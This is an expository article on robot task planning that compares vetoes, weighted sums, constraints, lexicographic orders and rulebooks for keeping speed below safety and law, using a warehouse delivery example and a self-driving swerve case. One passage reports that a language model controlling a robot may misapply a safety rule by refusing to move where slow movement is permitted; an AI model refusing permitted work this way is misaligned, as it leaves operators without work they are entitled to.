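# Keeping efficiency below safety and legal rules in robot task planning

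## What a task planner optimises and what a veto does

A task planner is the part of a robot's software that chooses a sequence of actions to reach a goal. Before the robot moves, the planner compares possible sequences, called candidate plans. A warehouse robot delivering a crate, for example, could cut through the aisle where people are working or go round the back. Planners generally favour the plan that takes the least time or energy, but sometimes that plan is also the most dangerous one, or one that breaks a rule. Ranking speed strictly below safety and law is meant to stop the planner from choosing a more dangerous or less lawful plan to save time. Whether a given planner follows that ranking depends a good deal on how its software combines the numbers it uses to score each concern.

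### From symbolic search to language models

Task planning is one level above motion control. *Integrated Task and Motion Planning* (Garrett, Chitnis and colleagues, 2020) describes motion planning as the search for a continuous, collision-free path through the positions that a robot's joints can take. A task planner works in discrete steps such as "pick up" and "put down". Each step has preconditions, which must hold before the robot can take it, and effects, which are the changes it makes. In the paper's kitchen example, five variables describe the world: where the robot is, where the pizza is, where the book is, what the robot is holding, and whether the pizza is cooked. Together they allow 600 possible states. To get a cooked pizza onto a plate, the planner returns eight actions, from walking to the pizza box to setting the pizza down.

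The two levels interact. A plan to put a pot on a burner fails if a kettle is already there, and the task planner then has to add a step to move the kettle.

For decades, planners of this kind used symbolic search. An engineer described the possible actions in a formal language, usually PDDL (the planning domain definition language), and a general-purpose algorithm searched for a sequence that reached the goal. Language models were added gradually. *Foundation Models in Robotics* (Psiris, Argyriou and colleagues, 2026) dates the first phase to 2018–2021, when models translated spoken requests into symbolic goals and hand-engineered software did the rest. In later systems, the model proposed the steps. One of these systems, SayCan, took requests like "make breakfast" and, according to *LLM-GROP* (2025), also considered whether the robot could carry out each action.

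Google's current system, described in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026), has a planner that watches video, talks with people, plans multi-step tasks and leaves motor execution to a lower-level model. According to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report, a humanoid robot on working Mercedes-Benz production lines divided the work the same way, with one model tracking the workflow and another moving the arms and hands. General-purpose models can also do the planning, as GPT-6 Astra does behind a set of safety gates in *LEASH* (2026).

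Some robots have no separate planner. A single network turns camera images and an instruction directly into movement, so there is no explicit plan to check. *Grounded Vision-Language Interpreter for Long-Horizon Bimanual Task and Motion Planning* (2025) objects that this makes it very hard to verify anything before the robot acts.

### Five ways across a warehouse

The efficiency objective is the quantity, such as time, energy or throughput, that the planner tries to improve once somebody has set the task. The safety score estimates how dangerous a plan is, for example its collision risk. The regulatory score measures whether, or how badly, a plan breaks a law, standard or site rule. The safety margin is the distance between what the robot does and the point at which harm occurs.

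The safety score and the safety margin are easy to confuse. Software computes the score before the robot moves, while the margin is a physical fact about the movement. For example, the software in *CSymPlan* (2026), a planning and control system for robot arms, treats every obstacle as larger than it is by a configured clearance. The researchers then measured the clearance the physical arm kept.

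Now take a warehouse robot with five candidate plans for one delivery. Risk is in expected collisions per million trips.

| Plan | Time (s) | Collisions per million trips | Rule broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 40 | speed limit |
| B | 55 | 10 | none |
| C | 70 | 9 | none |
| D | 160 | 1 | none |
| E | 50 | 5 | uses the emergency-exit corridor |

Plan E is five seconds faster than plan B and carries half the collision risk, presumably because the corridor is empty. A method that scores only time and collisions will therefore rank E above B, whatever weights it uses. But site rules forbid robots in that corridor because people may need it to escape a fire, and a collision estimate for ordinary trips leaves out that harm. Designers could widen the safety score to cover fires, blocked doors and whatever harm each further rule is meant to prevent. Giving rule-breaking its own score is simpler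 and doesn't assume that every such harm can be estimated.

Recent research has begun to assess whether a plan works separately from whether it is safe or follows the rules. In *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026), a simulation first tests whether a plan is physically possible, and a separate judge then tests whether it complies with the rules. *ResponsibleRobotBench* (2025), a set of test tasks for robot planners, reports task success, the safety of the final state and the handling of unsafe requests as separate metrics, so a poor safety record is visible even when the success rate is high.

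A veto is a check that removes a plan from consideration whatever its other merits. A veto on rule-breaking removes A and E and leaves B, C and D. It does not rank the remaining plans, and there may be none left. In CSymPlan, the robot holds, replans or stops when no certified action is available. The researchers count a stop separately from a safety violation, which makes the downside of a veto visible as unfinished work.

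### What a fixed penalty buys

The common alternative is a weighted sum, in which the planner multiplies each objective by a fixed weight, adds the results, and picks the plan with the lowest total. Suppose each second adds 1 to the total, each expected collision per million trips adds 1, and each broken rule adds 20. The planner will then accept a delay of up to one second per trip to avoid one collision in a million trips. These weights implicitly equate one collision with a million seconds of robot time, or about eleven and a half days.

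| Plan | Total, original route | Total, route three times as long |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 260 |
| B | 65 | 195 |
| C | 79 | 237 |
| D | 161 | 483 |
| E | 75 | 185 |

On the original route, the sum gives the lawful answer, B, which scores 65 against E's 75 (lower is better). If the route is three times as long, and time and risk both triple, E wins with 185 against B's 195, even though the weights and rules are the same. E's lead before the penalty grows from 10 points to 30, while the penalty for using the corridor stays at 20.

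The order reverses at twice the original length. Raising the penalty to 200 only moves the reversal to twenty times the original length. Scaling the penalty with the route would keep B ahead here, but travel through the emergency corridor would then carry a penalty per metre, which a good enough shortcut could outweigh.

Planning languages have allowed both treatments since at least 2006. In *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3*, Gerevini and Long (2006) distinguished strong constraints, which every valid plan must satisfy, from soft ones, which a plan may violate for a penalty. They gave safety conditions, legal constraints and operating procedures as examples of strong constraints. Each soft constraint has a numerical weight, which is added to the plan's total when the plan breaks it, as in "20 per rule broken". In one example, they express a preference for using every aeroplane over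 saving 100 units of fuel by making the penalty for an idle aeroplane 100 times the weight on fuel. A plan that saves 101 units by leaving one aeroplane idle would therefore score better. That trade may be acceptable for aeroplanes, but an engineer who enters the corridor ban in the same way lets the planner break it whenever doing so saves enough.

Researchers who train robots with rewards ran into the same problem years ago. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) compared several fixed penalties on a simulated task. With a coefficient of 1, the trained robot earned its reward but incurred massive constraint costs, and with a coefficient of 5, it kept those costs down but never learned to earn any reward. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) found that the penalty had to be larger where more reward was available, which is the result closest to the long route. In *Value constrained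 model-free continuous control* (2019), no single weight performed well across different target speeds. These experiments concern training rather than choosing among finished plans, but the same arithmetic applies.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) explain in *Position* that a penalty coefficient sets the rate at which one objective is traded for another, but doesn't set the level a requirement has to meet. A coefficient that works for one task may well fail on another.

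A veto on rule-breaking has no such rate, so it removes A and E at every route length. But the veto covers only legality. If the weighted sum then chooses among B, C and D, it takes B, which has ten times the collision risk of D, because the sum still trades safety for time. A lexicographic order, in which a lower objective counts only between plans that tie on every higher one, would take D if safety ranked above time. Working systems can combine a weighted sum with a veto. In *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026), a weighted sum that includes collision probability ranks the candidates, and a separate shield can reject any of them, whatever its score.

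### An early ranking: Weld and Etzioni

Placing safety above the task is an old idea in planning. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, started from Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being, and asked what a planner would need in order to obey a similar law. In one of their everyday examples, a construction robot fills a pothole as ordered but leaves a steamroller and an oil slick on a busy highway. In another, a software agent told to free up disk space deletes irreplaceable files that nobody had backed up.

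A prohibition can be written as a constraint called "dont-disturb". For a condition C, it requires every instance of C that holds in the initial state of the world to still hold after each action in the plan. The constraint bars only new violations. If a file that ought to be private is already readable when the agent begins, the constraint does not require the agent to protect it. An agent that does nothing therefore satisfies every such constraint, so any set of them is consistent.

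The check runs while the planner is still building the plan. Before it adds an action, the planner compares each of the action's effects with each constraint. A clash leaves it four options:

- It can keep the action if the effect was already true at the start, since then nothing new goes wrong.
- If the effect occurs only under some condition, the planner can make sure that the condition is false.
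- It can arrange matters so that the effect does no harm, for instance by copying a file to tape before deleting it.
- Failing all of these, it must refuse the action and look for another way to the goal.

Dont-disturb constraints override direct human orders, so an order goes unfulfilled if the agent can't carry it out without violating one. Orders override a weaker kind of constraint, "restore", which requires the agent to tidy up after itself where it can.

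Weld and Etzioni's planner largely ignores efficiency and accepts any plan that reaches the goal within the constraints. They chose this deliberately, because a planner that looks for the best plan may have to examine all of them. For the same reason, they suggested a constraint for limiting resource use, "min-consume", but left it as an open problem. Given the speed limit and the corridor ban as dont-disturb constraints, such a planner would return B, C or D, whichever its search reached first. It would not favour plans that run close to a limit. It also assumes complete and correct information, fully predictable actions and no other source of change in the world, so it cannot represent a risk of ten collisions per million trips.

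The same ranking now appears in prompts, written in plain English. In *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026), the researchers instructed language models controlling a robot to treat the safety rules as overriding any operator command. One rule capped the robot's speed at 30% whenever a person was within a metre. Unlike Weld and Etzioni's planner, which cannot add an action that its own check rejects, a language model can read the rule and still misapply it, for instance by refusing to move at all where the rule permits slow movement.

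### What "subordinated" can mean

An engineer who says that efficiency ranks below safety and law may be answering any of three questions, and the answer can be yes to one but no to another.

If a planner chooses plans by a weighted sum, efficiency can outweigh a worse safety or regulatory score, as the long route shows. A veto on rule-breaking plans prevents efficiency from outweighing the law, but efficiency may still outweigh safety among the plans that remain.

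Efficiency may also influence the scores and thresholds themselves. A threshold is a fixed limit below which all values of a score count as equally acceptable. If the warehouse sets one at 5 collisions per million trips, D is the only lawful plan that qualifies, and it takes 160 seconds. Deliveries run late, so the managers raise the limit to 10, and the planner now sends the robot by plan B in 55 seconds. Time never outweighed risk inside the planner, but it did in the managers' decision to raise the limit.

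The real safety margin can shrink even if nobody changes the limit of 10. A planner that looks for the fastest plan within the limit still chooses B, which is exactly at the limit, over D, which has a tenth of the risk. The estimate for B may also be wrong. If the true figure is 30, the robot is running at three times the risk that anyone agreed to, even though B passed all the planner's checks.

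## Priority orders compared with weights and constraints

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) compares three optimisation problems that treat cost and risk differently. In the table, x is a candidate plan, T(x) is its time in seconds, and R(x) is its risk in expected collisions per million trips.

| Formulation | Problem | Number the designer supplies |
|---|---|---|
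| Weighted sum | minimise T(x) + λR(x) | λ, the weight on risk |
| Constrained formulation | minimise T(x) subject to R(x) ≤ δ | δ, the threshold |
| Lexicographic order | minimise R(x), then T(x) among the plans that tie | none |

In the warehouse, the veto on rule-breaking leaves B (55 seconds, risk 10), C (70 seconds, risk 9) and D (160 seconds, risk 1).

| Formulation | Setting | Plan chosen |
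|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | λ below 11.7 | B |
| Weighted sum | λ above 11.7 | D |
| Constrained | δ = 10 | B |
| Constrained | δ = 9 | C |
| Constrained | δ = 5 | D |
| Constrained | δ = 0.5 | none |
| Lexicographic | – | D |

The weighted sum switches from B to D at 11.7 because D takes 105 seconds longer and has 9 fewer expected collisions per million, and 105 divided by 9 is about 11.7. No weight selects C, the compromise, although a threshold of 9 does. For C to beat B, λ has to exceed 15, and by then D already beats both.

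The lexicographic problem is usually solved as a series of constrained problems. *A Homotopy Framework for Constrained Multiobjective Optimization* (2026) describes this procedure, which optimises the most important objective alone, then optimises the next while holding the first at its best value, and so on down the list. With all five plans and the order "rules, risk, time", the first step finds that the fewest rules a plan can break is zero, and keeps B, C and D. The second step finds that the lowest risk among those is 1 and keeps only D, so the third step is unnecessary.

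A lexicographic order is therefore a constrained problem in which the threshold is the best value available. Given a finite list of plans, it always returns one, even when no plan meets a fixed threshold of 0.5. But it sets no upper limit on risk, so it would select the safest lawful plan even if that plan's risk were 4,000.

### How often time gets a say

If the risk score is continuous, a planner using a strict order will hardly ever choose a route based on time. Suppose it finds a lawful route that takes 61 seconds at a risk of 1.0001. It would still choose D, which takes 160 seconds at a risk of 1. Few collision estimates are accurate to four decimal places, so the planner would be taking 99 seconds longer because of a difference that is probably noise.

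Rule-breaking scores behave differently when they are simply yes or no. Three of the five warehouse plans tie on that score, so the objectives below it can affect which plan is chosen. A small example in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* has ties in the risk score too, because leaving any of several marked cells carries the same 0.1 probability of harm. From one starting cell, the best policy goes left because it is safer, giving up a large reward on the right. From another, both directions are equally safe, so the policy goes right and collects the reward.

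### The axiom that a strict order rejects

The standard theory of rational choice under uncertainty, due to von Neumann and Morgenstern, concerns preferences between lotteries. A lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each, so a delivery plan with a small chance of collision is one. The theory has four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the chooser prefers one or is indifferent between them.
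- Transitivity: a chooser who ranks p at least as high as q, and q at least as high as r, ranks p at least as high as r.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which of them the chooser prefers.
- Continuity: if q lies between p and r in the ranking, some mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q.

Preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if they amount to maximising the expected value of a single number, called utility.

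The continuity axiom requires a chooser to trade safety against speed. Suppose a robot can either make a harmless delivery in 160 seconds or take a gamble that ends in a harmless delivery in 55 seconds or a collision. Under the axiom, there must be some probability of collision at which the chooser is indifferent between the two options. For a weighted sum that treats each second as equal to a one-in-a-million chance of collision, that probability is about 105 in a million.

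Hausner proved in 1954 that if the chooser keeps the first three axioms and drops Continuity, lotteries still have expected utilities, but each utility is a list of numbers, and the chooser compares the lists lexicographically. His theorem does not specify the length of the list. Shakerinava and colleagues give a condition, which they call Safety First, that fixes it at two. The condition singles out a critically unsafe outcome. For any two lotteries p and q that contain only safe outcomes, mixing the unsafe outcome into p with any probability above zero must make p worse than q, even if p was much better before.

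This breaks Continuity. If p is better than q, adding any danger to p makes it worse than q, so no mixture is exactly as good as q. It also means that the better of any two lotteries is the one with the higher probability of safety, and ordinary utility counts only if those probabilities are equal. For the warehouse, that gives D.

Under the axiom, every outcome in the unsafe class is equally bad. If a designer puts both bruises and deaths in that class, a plan with a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone ranks above a plan with a two-in-a-million chance of bruising someone. Separating deaths from bruises requires more entries in the list, which Hausner's general theorem allows, but then even a tiny reduction in the chance of death outranks preventing any number of bruises.

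### Deciding one step at a time

A robot often can't commit to a whole plan at the start, because a door may be shut or a person may step into the aisle. Researchers usually model this problem as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, and a reward or penalty for each step. A policy assigns each state an action, or sometimes probabilities over actions. In a finite process with one discounted reward, at least one policy that doesn't randomise is optimal from every starting state.

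A constrained Markov decision process has several reward functions. Csaba Szepesvári's blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) explains that one of them sets the objective and the others restrict what policies can do. The restrictions apply to expected totals, so a policy may exceed a limit on some trips if it stays below that limit on others. A lexicographic process also has several rewards, but it ranks policies by the first, then the second, and so on.

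Shakerinava and colleagues prove that finite lexicographic processes, like ordinary ones, have a deterministic policy that is optimal from every starting state, provided they meet a condition that corresponds to a discount factor below 1. Constrained processes may have no policy that is optimal from every starting state, and their optimal policies may have to be randomized.

In the warehouse example, randomising can reduce the average time. With a limit of 9 on expected risk, plan C meets the limit and takes 70 seconds. A robot that chooses at random, taking B with probability 8/9 and D with probability 1/9, also has an expected risk of 9 but averages 66.7 seconds. However, it takes B, which has a risk of 10, on about eight of every nine trips. If the site rule means that no single trip may exceed 9, a limit on expected risk does not enforce it.

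In much the same way, a limit can make the right action depend on where the trip began, even when everything ahead of the robot is the same. Suppose the limit is 10 and trips begin at one of two loading bays, both of which lead to the junction where the robot chooses among B, C and D. The route from the first bay adds no risk, so the robot can take B. The route from the second bay adds an unavoidable risk of 1, so B would bring the total to 11 and the robot must choose differently. Under a strict order, the robot takes D from either bay.

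Both problems stem from a violation of Independence. With a limit of 10, the planner prefers B to D. If a coin toss now sends the robot on a different errand with a risk of 12 half the time, the average risk is 11 with B, which is over the limit, and 6.5 with D. The planner then has to prefer D, although B and D have not changed. Shakerinava and colleagues cite *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, by Bowling, Martin and colleagues, for the general result that constrained processes violate both Independence and Continuity. Lexicographic processes violate only Continuity.

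A deterministic policy is a practical advantage for a robot that people have to inspect and certify, because an inspector can test it one state at a time and expect the same behaviour later. This advantage doesn't show which formulation ranks the plans correctly.

### Whether a large weight can imitate precedence

Any λ above 11.7 makes the weighted sum choose D, just as the strict order does. Whether a very large weight can replace a lexicographic method depends on the set of plans. If we add a lawful plan that takes 1,000 seconds at a risk of 0.9, the strict order chooses the new plan, but the weighted sum still chooses D until λ exceeds 8,400, because the new plan takes 840 seconds longer than D and reduces the risk by 0.1.

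For a finite set of plans, a large enough weight on risk always reproduces the strict order. The weight has to exceed the largest difference in time divided by the smallest non-zero difference in risk. For example, if the software records risk in whole collisions per million and no two plans differ by more than 600 seconds, any weight above 600 is enough. Shakerinava and colleagues also acknowledge that a simpler single reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed.

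If risk can take any value in a range, differences in risk can be arbitrarily small, so no weight is large enough to make the safer plan always rank first. No other formula that gives each plan a single number works either. Suppose one did rank every combination of risk and time correctly. At each level of risk, the fastest and slowest plans would receive different numbers. The gaps between these pairs of numbers could not overlap, since every plan at a lower risk has to outrank every plan at a higher one. Each gap would contain a fraction, so there would have to be at least as many fractions as levels of risk. This is impossible because the points in a continuous range, unlike the fractions, can't be listed one by one.

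Linear problems are an exception. Their objectives and constraints are all sums of variables multiplied by constants, as when a planner divides loads among routes. Sherali and Soyster (1983), in *Preemptive and nonpreemptive multi-objective programming*, showed that a finite weight always suffices to preserve the priority order when the set of allowed solutions is bounded and not empty. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Linear Programming using Grossone Methodology*, by Cococcioni, Pappalardo and Sergeyev, calls this a powerful theoretical result but notes that finding the weight can take longer than optimizing the objectives one after another.

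Sugishita and Carvalho (2025), in *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems*, give a formula for a sufficient weight when all the coefficients are whole numbers. With k objectives, the most important gets the weight N to the power k − 1, the next N to the power k − 2, and the last gets 1. The order comes out right whenever

N ≥ 3 · Δ(A) · max ‖cⱼ‖₁.

Here A is the matrix of constraint coefficients, and Δ(A) is the largest absolute determinant of any of its square submatrices. The last term is the largest sum of absolute coefficients in any one objective. The proof relies on the fact that any solution that isn't optimal can be improved by moving in one of a limited set of integer directions. Such a move either leaves a higher-priority objective unchanged or changes it by at least one unit. It changes each lower-priority objective by at most N/3, which is too little to outweigh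 that unit once the weights apply.

The formula doesn't involve the limits on the right-hand side of the constraints, so a planner could keep the same N when the battery runs down or a deadline moves. It would need to recheck N if the coefficients changed, for example because every route became three times as long.

Weights of very different sizes can also make calculations unstable and less precise, as Fiaschi and Cococcioni (2021) warn in *A Non-Archimedean Interior Point Method for Solving Lexicographic Multi-Objective Quadratic Programming Problems*. Standard double-precision arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, so adding either 55 or 160 seconds to a penalty of 10²⁰ gives the same stored number, and the efficiency objective has no effect.

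Solving the objectives in sequence avoids this, but each stage adds a constraint, and in a quadratic problem these constraints can force a switch to a slower type of algorithm. Cococcioni and colleagues instead multiply the first objective by 1, the second by an infinitesimal, the third by the infinitesimal's square and so on, using an arithmetic that stores the infinitesimal parts separately. One run then solves the whole problem, and no amount of a lower objective can add up to one unit of a higher one. Fiaschi and Cococcioni extend the idea to quadratic problems. These methods make a strict order easier to compute, but they don't make ties more common.

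### The price inside a constraint

A penalty can also reproduce a threshold, provided that it applies only to the excess above the threshold. For a limit of 9, the planner would minimise

T(x) + ρ · max(0, R(x) − 9).

B incurs a penalty for one unit of excess, while C and D incur none. Any ρ above 15 gives C, which no ordinary weighted sum can select.

The general result is the exact-penalty theorem. It applies to convex problems, in which a blend of two solutions never scores worse than the same blend of their scores, and it requires at least one solution strictly within the limit. Let x* be the best solution within the limit. Then there is a number μ ≥ 0, the Lagrange multiplier, for which T(x) + μ(R(x) − δ) is never below T(x*). If ρ is greater than μ, penalising the excess at rate ρ gives exactly the same solutions as the constraint. This is because the penalised total is at least T(x)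 + μ(R(x) − δ), plus (ρ − μ) times the excess. The first part is never below T(x*), and the second is positive for every solution over the limit, so every such solution has a higher penalised total than x*.

The multiplier is itself an exchange rate between risk and time. If we allow random mixtures of the warehouse plans, which makes the problem convex, the best average time is 66.7 seconds at a risk limit of 9, 55 seconds at a limit of 10, and 78.3 seconds at a limit of 8. Each one-unit change in the limit therefore changes the time by about 11.7 seconds, which is the multiplier. This is also the weight at which an ordinary weighted sum switches between B and D.

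With a constraint, the designer chooses the risk limit δ and the calculation finds the weight on risk, whereas in a weighted sum the designer chooses the weight. At a limit of 12, the weight is zero because B, the fastest lawful plan, already meets the limit. Both formulations trade time for risk, but the constraint doesn't allow risk above δ.

A strict order sets δ at the lowest achievable risk. No solution can then have risk strictly below δ, so the theorem's guarantee no longer applies. For example, a robot might be able to choose any risk level r from zero upwards and take 100 − 10√r seconds. As r approaches zero, the time saved per unit of added risk grows without limit. A weighted sum with weight λ is minimized at r = 25/λ², which is 0.25 for a weight of 10 and 0.0025 for a weight of 100, so no finite weight brings the risk to zero. A finite weight can work for linear problems because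 their slopes are never infinitely steep.

Penalties also need caution in problems with two decision-makers, where a follower responds to a leader's choice. Sugishita and Carvalho found that a large enough penalty can replace the leader's constraints only if the original problem has a solution and the penalised one can't improve without limit. An earlier published theorem left out the second condition, and they give an example where, without it, the penalty method fails however large the penalty. Their example for the first condition is closer to the warehouse. The problem has no valid solution, yet the penalised version returns an answer that breaks the constraint, again at every penalty size. If B, C and D were all blocked, a penalty on rule-breaking would likewise send the robot down the emergency corridor, whereas a veto would return no plan.

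### Computing a strict order layer by layer

Value iteration is a standard way to solve a Markov decision process. The algorithm stores an estimate of the remaining cost from each state. It updates each estimate by finding the action with the lowest expected total cost, which is the cost of the next step plus the estimated cost from wherever that step leads. It repeats this until the estimates settle.

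*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max–Sum Costs* (Zhang, Muhammetkulyyev and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to a list of objectives. The first layer computes the best achievable value of the most important cost and, in every state, keeps only the actions whose cost is within a small tolerance ε of the best. The second layer runs value iteration on the next cost, using only those actions. Each further layer narrows the choice again. With ε at zero, the priority order is strict. With a larger ε, near-ties count as ties, so time affects more of the choices.

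Their top-priority cost is that of the worst single step of a journey. A sum suits quantities that the robot uses up, such as time or energy, but it can be low even when one step is dangerous. Suppose the cost measures how tightly the robot squeezes past an obstacle. One route has ten steps that each cost 20, and another has three steps that cost 20, 90 and 20. A planner that adds up the costs chooses the second route, because its total is 130 rather than 200. But one step that is too tight can ruin the journey, however roomy the others are. A planner that minimises the worst step chooses the first route, where no step costs more than 20.

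Ordinary value iteration can't handle worst-step costs, because the average of a maximum is not the maximum of the averages. Suppose the robot has already taken a step that cost 20, and the worst step ahead will cost either 10 or 30 with equal probability. The worst step of the whole journey will then cost either 20 or 30 with equal probability, an average of 25. Averaging the worst step ahead first gives 20, and the maximum of that and the 20 already incurred is only 20. Zhang and colleagues solve this problem by adding the highest cost so far to each state's description.

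This means that once the robot has taken a step that cost 30, further steps costing 30 or less don't count against it, so it may circle for ever to avoid a costlier step on the way to the goal. The researchers therefore impose a time limit and a large penalty for failing to arrive. In their first experiment, the limit is 200 steps and the penalty is a million. The penalty is again a fixed weight, this time on finishing the task. The simulated robot sometimes slips into the wrong cell, so it isn't certain to arrive within 200 steps, and a change in danger could outweigh a small enough change in its chance of failure.

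The experiments used a grid where most cells cost 20. To cross from left to right, the robot had to pass through one of two gateway cells, which cost 90 and 30. It chose the one that cost 30, both when the worst step was the only objective and when the researchers added total cost as a second priority, along with a list of places to visit in order. They did not compare the method with a planner that minimised total cost, so the experiments show that it works as designed but not how much danger it avoids.

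In the first experiment's example run, the robot entered the lower-cost gateway five times, perhaps partly because it slipped. The worst-step cost is 30 whether it enters once or five times. If each entry carried its own chance of hitting someone, five entries would be roughly five times as dangerous, and a sum would be the better measure. The worst-step cost suits hazards that depend on how severe a single moment is, such as speed near a person or clearance from a wall, but not collision probabilities, which accumulate over a journey.

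### Any price for a tiny reduction in risk

The main objection to a strict order is that it accepts any loss in a lower-ranked objective for any gain, however small, in a higher-ranked one. A lawful route that took ten hours at a risk of 0.999 would rank above D, which takes under three minutes at a risk of 1. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that lexicographic objectives are appropriate only where trade-offs aren't possible, and that such cases may be less common in practice.

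Applied literally, the order would also keep the robot in its dock. A parked robot has practically no collision risk, so "do not deliver" would rank above every delivery plan if it were an option. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by requiring every policy to reach the goal. That is sensible, but it places the delivery itself above safety and only the speed of the delivery below it. A designer who also wants the robot to give up on dangerous jobs needs to limit the risk allowed for any delivery.

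One reply is to make the order less sensitive. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies thresholded orders, in which differences in a higher objective stop counting once the values meet a threshold. With a risk threshold of 10, B, C and D tie on risk, and B ranks first because it takes the least time. If no plan meets the threshold, the order can still rank the least risky one first, whereas the constrained formulation has no solution.

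A tolerance measured from the best available plan sets a cut-off that changes with that plan. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines it in stages, first keeping every policy that falls short of the best by no more than a set amount, then comparing those policies on the next objective. With a tolerance of 8, the planner keeps D and C and chooses C. If D becomes unavailable, the best risk rises to 9, the cut-off rises to 17, and the planner chooses B. With a fixed threshold of 9, it would still choose C.

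The planner has to measure the shortfall from the plan with the lowest risk, because comparing plans in pairs can produce a cycle. Suppose two plans tie on risk whenever their risks differ by no more than 5, and add a plan F that takes 100 seconds at a risk of 5. F ties with D on risk and beats it on time. C ties with F on risk and beats it on time. But the risks of C and D differ by 8, so D beats C. If the planner instead measures from the lowest risk, which is 1, the cut-off is 6. Only D and F meet it, and the planner chooses F because it is faster.

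Thresholds and tolerances free the planner from having to reduce risk however much time it takes, but they create an abrupt cutoff. If the risk limit is 10, no time saving can justify a risk of 10.1, and cutting the risk from 10 to 1 has no value.

Another reply is to drop Completeness, the assumption that the chooser can rank every pair of options. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, consider a machine that learns a person's preferences from their choices. A person who has to choose between two options they can't compare may choose one today and the other tomorrow. A machine that assumes every pair has a ranking will treat this as irrational. In the warehouse, a manager might be sure that E is unacceptable but have no settled view on whether B is better than D. A planner with incomplete preferences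 could rule out E, keep B, C and D, and ask the manager.

Benavoli and colleagues retain strict priority, arguing that an instruction to shut down should take absolute precedence over the machine's other tasks. This requires utilities in which no amount of the lower good adds up to the higher one. The objection that strict priority sacrifices any amount of the lower good for a tiny gain in the higher one has less force here, because the machine either obeys the instruction or doesn't. The same is true of a ban on using the emergency corridor. Collision risk, however, is a matter of degree, and a manager who answers the planner's question by choosing B over D has accepted nine more expected collisions per million trips to save 105 seconds on each.

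## Rulebooks and the case where every plan breaks a rule

Three of the five warehouse plans break no rule, so a planner that vetoes rule-breaking plans can still choose among them. A self-driving car can run out of lawful plans within a second. Iowa State University's *For autonomous robots, not all rules are equal* describes a pedestrian who steps off the kerb in front of a car that can avoid them only by crossing the centre line. If the planner vetoes both crossing the line and hitting people, it has no plan to return. A rulebook is a way of ranking plans that still produces an answer in such a case.

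### How a rulebook compares plans

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues introduced rulebooks for nuTonomy's self-driving cars in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). They define a rule as a function that takes a complete outcome, including the movements of everyone else on the road, and returns a number. Zero means full compliance, and a larger number means a worse violation. For a speed limit, the number could be the seconds the car spends above it. For harm to people, they suggest the kinetic energy that the car transfers to human bodies. They advise against yes-or-no scores because a car that has to break a rule should still break it as little as possible. Path length and delay also count as rules, usually with low priority.

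A rulebook is a finite set of rules together with a preorder, which here is the relation "ranks no higher than". The relation has to be reflexive (every rule ranks no higher than itself) and transitive (if a ranks no higher than b, and b no higher than c, then a ranks no higher than c). It doesn't have to connect every pair of rules, so any two rules are in one of three positions:

- Ranked: one has strictly higher priority. In *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026), avoiding collisions ranks above using turn signals correctly.
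- Equal: each ranks no higher than the other.
- Incomparable: the relation doesn't hold in either direction.

Plan x is at least as good as plan y if, for every rule on which x does worse, x does better on some rule of strictly higher priority. In symbols,

for every r with r(x) > r(y), there is an r′ > r with r′(x) < r′(y).

Plan x is strictly better than plan y if x passes this test against y but y fails it against x. A plan is optimal if no other plan is strictly better. When the rules form a single chain from highest to lowest priority, the test gives the lexicographic order.

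Suppose the car has three plans when the pedestrian steps out, and the opposite lane is empty.

| Plan | Speed on hitting the pedestrian (km/h) | Distance over the centre line (m) | Delay (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Short swerve | 0 | 12 | 3 |
| Long swerve | 0 | 20 | 1 |

Suppose harm to people ranks above both the centre-line rule and delay, and neither of those two ranks above the other. Compared with braking, the short swerve is worse only on the centre-line rule and better on harm, which ranks higher, so it passes the test. Braking fails against the short swerve because it is worse on harm, and no rule ranks above harm. The long swerve beats braking in the same way. The two swerves tie on harm, and each is worse than the other on one of the remaining rules, so neither passes against the other and both are optimal.

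The short swerve is the better plan if the designer ranks the centre line above delay, and the long one is better if the ranking is reversed. If the designer leaves the two rules incomparable, the planner needs a way to choose between the optimal plans that isn't in the rulebook. A planner that takes the faster one has in effect ranked delay above the centre line, so efficiency is below the law only if the rulebook contains that priority.

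The test gives the same result here whether the two rules are equal or incomparable. But designers may merge equal rules into one score, for example by adding them with positive weights. In an experiment with nuTonomy's research car, Censi and colleagues merged a penalty for changing lanes too close to a junction with a penalty for turning sharply, and the car's path depended on the weight they chose. If delay had the same rank as a traffic rule, designers could merge those two as well, and the planner could then accept a worse violation of the rule to reduce delay, which the ranking was supposed to prevent.

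### From fifteen rules to a general method

In 2019, nuTonomy's production code had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including "do not scare farm animals", in about a dozen ranked groups. *Safety of the Intended Driving Behavior Using Rulebooks* (2021) connected rulebooks to SOTIF, a car industry safety process that starts from a full description of what the vehicle is meant to do. Nobody can list the correct action for every traffic situation, so the paper proposes using a rulebook as the description.

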